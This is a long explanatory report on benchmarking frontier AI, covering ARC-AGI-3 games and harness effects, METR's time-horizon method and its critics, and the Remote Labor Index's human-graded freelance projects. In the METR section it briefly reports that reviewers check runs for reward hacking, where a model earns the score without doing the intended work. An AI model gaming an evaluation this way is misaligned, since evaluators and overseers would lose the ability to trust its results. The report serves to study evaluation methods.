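The Foundation originally used the second-best human player on each level as the baseline. It found that in at least one game an early guess could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky player could set a standard that skill alone could not reach. It switched to the median player and raised the cap from 100% to 115%. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The median covers only people who completed the level, so the baseline describes a typical successful player. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

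### A walk through one game

In the public game cd82, the player wins a level by using a container and a supply of paint to recreate the target picture in the top left corner. One key rotates the container, and another dips it in paint or pours the paint out. The player has to discover that the container's direction controls where the paint goes. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, and two of the others could not get past level 2.

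ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models went wrong in the same game. By step four, Opus 4.7 had found that one key rotated the container, and by step six that another moved the paint. But it never combined these facts into a plan, and it scored 0%. GPT-5.5 treated the game as a simulation of falling sand or as Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with colour.

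The Foundation found these explanations by having AI coding tools compare 160 recordings with written solutions, then checking the findings by hand. The recordings also showed that a model can win a level without understanding it. Opus won one level of ka59 while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never corrected its mistake.

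### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the testing window was short, so the Foundation tested that model at only one level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before it responds.

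In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's software. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. With the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is a very large increase.

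OpenAI had found in July that changing two harness settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with the model producing one sixth as much output. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about the last 42 screens. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces the older part of a long history with a summary. With these changes, the model also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The 38.3% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the harder semi-private games.

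### One model, twelve results

The Foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the provider adapter also preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, provider adapter (nearest $100) |
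|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The same model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. With the standard harness, more reasoning effort mostly helped, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so most differences between the adapter's scores amount to less than one game. More effort often cost less, perhaps because a model that figures out a game needs fewer turns to finish it.

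It is unclear which column shows what Astra can do. The Foundation argues that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and that using the same harness for every company makes comparisons fair. But a model trained to rely on stored reasoning is at a disadvantage when the harness discards it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* stresses that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the settings and the cost are reported.

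Newer results show that the choice of harness can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that in the figures the Foundation released on 4 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness at 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With its adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The Foundation's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but this score presumably comes from an adapter too, since it is well above the model's standard score.

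Some harnesses also contain solutions that people worked out. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it. The Foundation therefore keeps scores from specially built harnesses on a separate leaderboard. Storing a model's reasoning is a more general aid than a strategy for particular puzzles, and OpenAI's customers use the same settings for ordinary work. The adapter's score is probably more informative for someone deciding whether to use Astra.

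### How computing budgets change scores

The effect also occurs outside games. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied inference compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task. They gave six frontier models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a task counted as solved if any of them was right.

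On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million increased scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, but that figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. The gain was only about 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that evaluators already run with large budgets, and HealthBench, which covers medical questions. Newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can hide progress.

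In half of the attempts, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this information and 9.3 without it. Someone who doesn't know the answer to their question can't give this feedback, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how performance changes with the amount of computing used instead of giving a single score.

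Testing a model at twelve settings is practical when a program does the scoring, as it did for Astra. If the 55 games were instead pieces of professional work that each took an expert an hour to grade, grading one model at all twelve settings would take 660 hours.

### The cost of computing

Evaluators who save money on experts can still run out of money for computing. Astra's twelve runs cost about $358,500. If each of the 486 human testers attended once, they received roughly $56,000 to $82,000 in fees and bonuses, less than a quarter of what Astra's runs cost. The Foundation has to pay for computing again with each new model. An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and each of Astra's runs exceeded that limit.

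The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project tests AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to the Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That averages less than $2 per run, but costs varied widely. Testing one agent once on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829.

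The $40,000 covered only one attempt at each task. Eight attempts would cost about $320,000, and repetition matters because agents are inconsistent. On a customer service benchmark, a 60% success rate on a single run could fall to 25% when an agent had to succeed all eight times. Spending more on each run does not reliably improve results. On a web browsing test, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

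With older benchmarks of short questions, evaluators could cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best general method in the article cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5, because every remaining task involves a long run. Independent academics and government institutes may therefore be unable to pay for a thorough test of a frontier agent, even when the grading is free.

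### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what people use general models for, mostly on purpose. The games contain no language, so they don't test whether a model can follow a written request or explain its decision. They also require no knowledge of law, medicine or accounting. Players have to discover the goal, but there always is one, and a program can check whether they have reached it. In office work, colleagues may disagree about the goal, and several results may be acceptable. A model scores higher if it wins a level in fewer actions, but the games have no equivalent of a report that is accurate but badly argued.

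The measure of efficiency is also narrow, because it counts only moves in the game as actions and a model can do any amount of reasoning between them. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its best run cost about $342 per game, roughly 27 times the approximately $13 that the Foundation paid people per attempted game before bonuses. The cost comparison is loose, since much of the payment to people was for coming to the testing centre.

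The Foundation acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 has a tightly bounded format with fixed rules and goals and does not represent the complexity of the real world. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not consider it proof of AGI.

Low scores need the same caution. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same spring that it solved more than a third of FrontierMath's hardest tier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the month that OpenAI credited it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Anyone relying on ARC-AGI-3 alone would have badly underestimated both models. High scores can lead people to overestimate a model. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on tasks from their work.

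### Can one benchmark stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that a single benchmark cannot measure general progress in AI. Their title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, and a door marked "everything else" leads outside. The paper compares this museum with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests, both of which researchers had treated as measures of general progress. Any dataset is finite, and particular people assemble it for particular purposes. Adding more examples does not make it a neutral sample of everything, because "everything" has no definite boundary. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for specific,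 well-defined tasks and supplementing them with other methods, such as audits and error analysis.

Chollet's approach may avoid this objection because ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure the ability to learn rather than to sample what people do. A system that learned efficiently enough could acquire the skills for any task. But this works only if efficient learning in grid games predicts efficient learning elsewhere, for instance in a hospital, where feedback may take weeks and mistakes may be irreversible. To test that, evaluators would have to measure learning in other settings too and compare the results.

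ARC-AGI-3 is easier to defend as a test of one ability. When a model fails to write a good contract, an evaluator may not know whether it lacked legal knowledge, misread the request or planned badly. The games rule out most of these explanations, and the recordings show where a model went wrong. In cd82, Opus 4.7 identified what both keys did but could not turn this into a plan, which a broad test of office work could not easily have shown. The 2019 puzzles were useful in a similar way. They stayed difficult while language models improved at almost everything else, and then scores rose when models that reason at length arrived.

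Even so, the harness results show that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on memory as well as learning. A model that discovers a rule and then loses its record of the rule scores about the same as one that never discovered it. Evaluators noticed this only because they ran the same model with different kinds of memory.

The Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can invent new ideas, and hopes to launch it in early 2027. Scoring will be harder than in earlier versions if the designers do not know the best answer in advance. For example, a program can check whether an invention makes a calculation faster, but experts may have to judge whether a new scientific concept is any good.

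## METR's time horizon and the cost of timing people on long tasks

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled professionals. Hours of human work are easier to grasp than a percentage on a set of puzzles, which is part of the reason METR's chart became widely known. But METR has to find professionals who will spend hours or days on a single task, whereas members of the public set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 in 90-minute sessions. As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, and each takes more expert time to measure.

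### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

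METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, by contrast, do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

METR then chooses a harness for the model on a small practice set and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the successes and failures. If *t* is the length of a task for people and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

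*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose that a model attempts five tasks six times each, with these results:

| Time a person needs | Successes in six runs |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 |
| 1 hour | 4 |
| 2 hours | 3 |
| 4 hours | 2 |
| 8 hours | 1 |

Each task is twice as long as the one before, and the successes fall evenly on either side of the two-hour task, so the best fit puts the 50% horizon at exactly two hours. The fitted β is about 1.1, which gives the model an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 35 minutes and 99% on tasks of about two minutes.

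A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR reports 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon, which many users would find more relevant. In the example, the 99% point lies at two minutes, while the shortest task takes 30 minutes. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time reliably. It would also need far more tasks overall, because small samples measure rare failures poorly. Estimating a success rate near 99% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 400 tasks. One broken task among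 100 would also reduce a perfect model's score to 99%.

METR still needs people when scoring is automatic. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model take a day in theory, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several reviewers have to check runs that look like reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the intended work.

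### How the task suite ran out

For the first version, published in March 2025, METR collected more than 800 human baselines, which took 2,529 hours, or about three hours per attempt. That is more than a year of full-time work for one person. Even so, only 14 of the 170 tasks were at least eight hours long.

In early 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. Human times were therefore least certain for the long tasks, which mattered most for measuring the newest models.

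The new tasks made the results more precise. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon went from 289 minutes, with a 95% interval reaching up to 1,268, to 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. But changing the tasks also changed the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Without a sampling frame, the choice of tasks affected the estimated speed of AI progress.

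In February 2026, the suite began to give imprecise estimates for the longest horizons. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones in the suite. David Rein, a GPQA co-author who works at METR, warned that the measurement was extremely noisy.

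Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of METR's task suite, at roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR employee had already doubted that colleagues could create similar software tasks fast enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

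### How much the human times can be trusted

METR treats the average human time for a task as exact and leaves out failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these two choices matter. Including the uncertainty in the human times made the intervals around the models' horizons 14% wider. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone giving up after six hours is evidence that the task is long. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

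The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would stay the same. Errors that vary with task length could still distort the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

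Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose at close to a steady rate outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth from GPT-4, at about four minutes, to o1, at about 40, fell within the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

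In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the results depend on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The complaint about size is fair for the longest tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Bias in who took part does less damage to the trend, for the reason ErnestScribbler's results show, but it is a good reason not to take a horizon of "12 hours" literally.

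### Are benchmarks of long tasks still worth building?

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan argues that benchmarks now cost too much and take too long to build. Two human baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than METR spent on all 800 baselines for the first version of its time horizon. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used for skilled AI work, the baselines would cost $480,000. Ten people working full time would need eight weeks. If the frontier time horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow by about a third in that time. Evaluators would also have to write the tasks and find those ten people first.

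Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI disagree, and benchmarks like MirrorCode support their case. In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and a computer checks whether the copy behaves like the original. The work can take a person a very long time, but nobody has to read the result. The original program also supplies the right answers, so no expert has to write them.

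This solves the grading problem but does not reduce Chan's 3,200 hours, all of which go to timing people. Evaluators who want to express the result in human hours still have to time someone or estimate how long the work would take. An estimate may be good enough, because an error of a factor of two shifts the horizon by one doubling, which is about four months of progress at METR's rate. Evaluators can also leave out human times and report which programs a model rebuilt.

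The more serious limit is that the approach suits only some kinds of work. The METR employee who doubted that new tasks would keep up also pointed to AI agents that had written a browser or a C compiler, or ported a large game. These projects would take people weeks or months, and all of them have a precise specification. Burnham and Adamczewski have a good answer to Chan for such work, but their answer does not help with a research plan or a business strategy, because there is no original to compare the result with.

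TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), shows what it costs to include people when the work is more open-ended. In each of its eight AI research tasks, a person or model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent carries out the experiments for everyone. An expert run cost $9,123, about 32 times the $282 cost of a run by the best-performing model, so one expert run on each task would cost about $73,000. Evaluators needed the expert runs to find that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts.

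METR has also tried comparing people and models by money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement. The model is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. Instead of timing people, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500.

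Six models then spent up to $10,000 each trying to improve on a record from March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The method saves a great deal of expert time, but it covers only one task, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. The contributors also said that most of their hours went into ideas that failed, so timing only the successful improvements would have missed most of the work.

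### The update of November 2026

METR published updated measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence about public models' ability to speed up AI research and development. METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended tasks that require judgement.

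Time horizons kept growing on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubled roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, compared with 131 days in the previous version. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, that rate gives about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra, which is reasonably close to the reported working week. The agreement may be partly luck, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

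The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. METR seems to have given up measured baselines in order to include longer tasks, a trade that evaluators have to make by Chan's arithmetic. A horizon of "a working week" now depends heavily on how well METR can guess the time a person would need. That horizon would also put Astra above 50% on Chan's hypothetical set of 32-hour tasks. If someone had started timing people for such a set in the spring, the best models might have scored above 50% on it soon after it was ready.

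The models did much worse on the judgement tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations for its own research. The staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

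On the evaluation-design task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Apparently, a design could pass that bar without being one that METR's staff would want to use. A model that could design good evaluations would take over some of the scarcest expert work, but so far METR's researchers have had to read and score the models' designs without getting a usable evaluation from them.

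METR cannot give a doubling time for judgement tasks as it can for software, because judgement tasks are few, people have to grade them, and a rating such as "borderline above the bar" has no obvious unit. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

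The difference between the two kinds of task may come from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result immediately, as in coding and mathematics. METR's original tasks can also be checked this way, so they measure models on the kind of work that training improves most.

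### Does the horizon overstate performance on real work?

The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the tasks that AI agents can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' work with agents. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were between six and nine hours, 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

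Those longer horizons come from a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on a general capability index into an 80% time horizon, not from METR's measurements. The highest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, and the gap would probably be larger if METR's number came from a newer model.

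OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data for checking the criticism at a 50% success rate as well. It estimates how often agents working on their own succeed at tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take people. The last two rows of the table apply METR's logistic formula to those rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
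| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October, agents at OpenAI could handle tasks of a little over two hours at 50% success, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks, which is about 18 times as long. The implied 80% horizon happens to match Naam's adjusted figure, but it is much less certain than the 50% horizon because it is far shorter than any task in the table.

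Much of the difference may come from how well the people doing the tasks know the project. METR times people who have never seen it, such as a new employee or a freelancer. OpenAI's researchers know their own code and can do the same work much faster. METR says its times probably overstate how long a professional would need, and Naam mentions estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If it were, a 40-hour METR task would take an insider four hours, less than twice the horizon implied by OpenAI's data. If it were only threefold, a sixfold gap between the horizons would remain.

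METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when graded on the whole piece of work instead of by automatic tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite.

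Naam also claims that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than the forecasts predict. Whether that is true depends on the success rate used. By the rough calculation in the table, the 50% horizon at OpenAI grew 2.6-fold between March and October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. The 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter. Agents seem to have become much more likely to complete a long task but not much more dependable on short ones, and a company would need that dependability before it stopped checking their work. The data on shorter tasks could change this conclusion, since the 80% horizon is an extrapolation.

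These figures also have weaknesses, because OpenAI estimates both task length and whether the agent succeeded, and researchers may give agents different kinds of work as they learn what agents can do. Naam is right that METR's horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unaided in a real job. METR gives the same warning and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. But the OpenAI data do not support Witkin's stronger claim that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark, because agents also succeed less often on longer real research tasks, and their success rate has risen quickly over time.

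Length is only part of what makes a task hard, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates would help a research manager decide what to delegate more than any single time horizon would, but OpenAI could calculate them only because it has records of its own researchers' work.

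## The Remote Labor Index and the attempt to replace human judges

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) also draws on work that freelancers have already done, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, released it in October 2025. An AI agent receives a client's instructions and files, and people decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

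### Buying finished projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought projects the freelancers had already finished. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the deliverable, which is the work the professional handed over. They collected 550 projects at an average price of $41, or about $22,600 in total. After removing unsuitable projects and adding a few from other sources, they had 240, which represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

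The Remote Labor Index collected nearly twice as many hours of work as Chan's hypothetical set of 32-hour tasks would need, for under a twentieth of the cost. However, the freelancers reported their own times and prices, and 16% of the projects have no reported time.

The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but a few large projects pull these averages up. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

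The Remote Labor Index used Upwork's list of 64 categories of work as a rough sampling frame and included 23 of them. It left out physical work such as photography, and work that depends on a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. It also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, and anything that graders could not view in a web browser. It excluded most legal work because of the personal information in it, and content writing because AI could already do many of those projects.

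These choices affect the score in both directions. Including content writing would have raised it, while including projects that require dealing with a client might have lowered it. Jobs on Upwork also lean more towards software than the list of categories suggests, and software is among the things AI agents do best. A score of 16% therefore does not mean that AI could do 16% of freelance work.

### How people grade the projects

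Trained evaluators read the brief, look at the professional's deliverable and compare the AI's with it. They give one of three ratings, with a written reason:

1. The AI's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's or is much worse, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and the AI's work is better overall.

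Three people rate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues had tried rubrics but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of a professional standard.

Each rating took 11.4 minutes on average. With three ratings for each of 240 projects, grading one model takes about 137 hours, less time than a professional would need for five average projects. Grading was quick partly because much of the work was bad, and evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer as the work improves.

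The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was to be expected because nearly all the deliverables failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of them at random would also agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators made the harder judgement of comparing two AI deliverables, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The audits are better evidence that the grading was sound. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted. Two of the researchers also regraded one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. But with a sample that small, they could only rule out a wrongful rejection rate above 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time.

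### What a judge has to inspect

In one project, a client wants a redesigned bathroom and new furniture layouts for a flat, which together require more than 25 files. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from the land registry, photographs and extra measurements. The work includes three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a board of materials and a 3D model. It also includes six furniture layouts, a clean digital tracing of the original plan, and detailed drawings for lighting, electrical points, floor finishes and the toilet.

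Many possible mistakes only show up when a judge compares files. The registry plan uses metres, but the layouts must use feet and inches, so a 3.2-metre wall should appear as about 10 feet 6 inches. The new plan must include a door between the living room and the veranda that appears in one of the measurement files. The toilet must be where the client marked it, and the images must show the same room as the 3D model.

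GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without textures. A judge who looked only at the image might have accepted it, but could have rejected the whole project within a minute or two by opening the model. Claude Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but a client still would not accept the work.

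### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.2%. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three models: GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5, initially at 16.1%.

Fable 5's 16.1% success rate covers only 218 of the 240 projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it over concerns about its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a worst case of 14.6%, which assumes that the model would have failed all 22 missing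 projects. It succeeded on 35 projects, so if it had also succeeded on those 22, its rate would have been 23.8%.

The Center for AI Safety now gives Fable 5 a score of 15.8%. That is consistent with 38 successes out of 240 projects, so the evaluators probably completed the missing projects once they regained access. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so Fable 5 is clearly ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only five projects apart, which could easily be noise.

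Part of the rise since 2025 may come from how evaluators ran the models. In the first tests, agents could spend up to $30 per project but spent $2.34 on average. In the newer tests, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. A second AI agent also criticised each deliverable, and the first kept revising until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The harness had also affected earlier results, with GPT-5 scoring 1.7% in one and 0.8% in another.

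Fable 5 led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in July, and there seem to be no published scores for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. Scale Labs, which runs the human grading, acknowledges that the time and expense of expert evaluation make it hard to test new agents often. Outsiders cannot easily run the missing tests, because 230 of the projects are private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page without giving a reason.

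The new results also limit how widely METR's time horizon applies. On RLI, models succeeded about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, and perhaps slightly more often. Current models can write a large amount of code or produce digital art in minutes, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. RLI could miss a weak relationship between project length and success, because each model had at most a few dozen successes and the times were self-reported. Even so, a time horizon measured on software is a poor guide to whether an agent can finish a design project of the same length.

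### The machine judge

The Center for AI Safety tested whether a machine judge could take over the grading. It built the judge from a frontier model that could open both deliverables in real applications, inspect them and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. This was a fairly advanced judge by the standard of *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), which distinguishes judges that carry out explicit checks from simpler ones that return a verdict on whatever material they receive.

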